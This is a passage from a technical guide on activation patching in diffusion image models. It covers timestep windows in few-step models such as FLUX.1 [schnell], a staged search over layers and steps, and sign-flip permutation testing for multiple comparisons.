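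A single step in a few-step model covers far more of the denoising trajectory. The first step of FLUX.1 [schnell] spans about the same noise range as the first 19 steps of FLUX.1 [dev], so patching that one step is comparable to patching a 19-step window in FLUX.1 [dev]. A one-step patch is also more likely to damage the image in a few-step model. *InverFill* (2026), a paper on inpainting, notes that few-step models make large updates, so modifying an intermediate latent can easily cause artefacts. Control patches from unrelated prompts are therefore especially useful for these models.

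The test with finer steps is less reliable in these models because their training may cover only a few noise levels. A slower model with the same architecture, if one exists, is better for investigating a weak late effect.

### From all steps to a few

A search can start broadly and then narrow the timing. For a 50-step U-Net with 70 layers:

1. Patch each layer at every step on 50 prompts, which takes 3,500 images. If prompt switching is possible, run it on the same prompts to find out when the attribute stops responding.
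2. Take the ten layers with the largest effects and patch each in ten windows of five steps, using 50 new prompts. This takes 5,000 images. Add a few layers that showed no effect, since opposite early and late effects may have cancelled.
3. Where a window works, try shorter windows and shift their edges. If patching every step works but no window does, try longer windows instead. The first-$k$ and from-$k$ schedules then show how early the change can stop and how late it can start.
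4. Where late windows fail, run the tests for an idle layer, a fixed attribute and too few steps.
5. Repeat the few most important comparisons on new prompts and seeds.

Patching all 70 layers at each of the 50 steps separately would take 175,000 images for 50 prompts, and could still miss every effect that neighbouring steps share. The guidance scale should be the same at every step, so that it doesn't favour some windows of steps over others.

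Patching ten layers in each of ten windows gives 100 cells to test. At a 5% significance level, about five would appear significant even if no patch had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005 per cell. It is simple but often too strict here, because neighbouring windows and layers tend to give correlated results.

A sign-flip test accounts for the correlation between cells. For each prompt and cell, the experimenter subtracts the unpatched score from the patched one. If patching has no effect and these differences are symmetrical around zero, each is equally likely to be positive or negative. The experimenter chooses prompts at random and reverses the signs of all 100 differences for each chosen prompt, which preserves the correlations between cells. They then divide each cell's mean difference by its standard error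 and record the largest absolute value. After 10,000 repetitions, a cell counts as significant if its absolute value, calculated the same way from the original differences, exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

Even then, to show that the layer matters more at steps 6–10 than at steps 11–15, the experimenter has to test the difference between the two windows on the same prompts and seeds. A significant result in the first window and a non-significant one in the second isn't enough.
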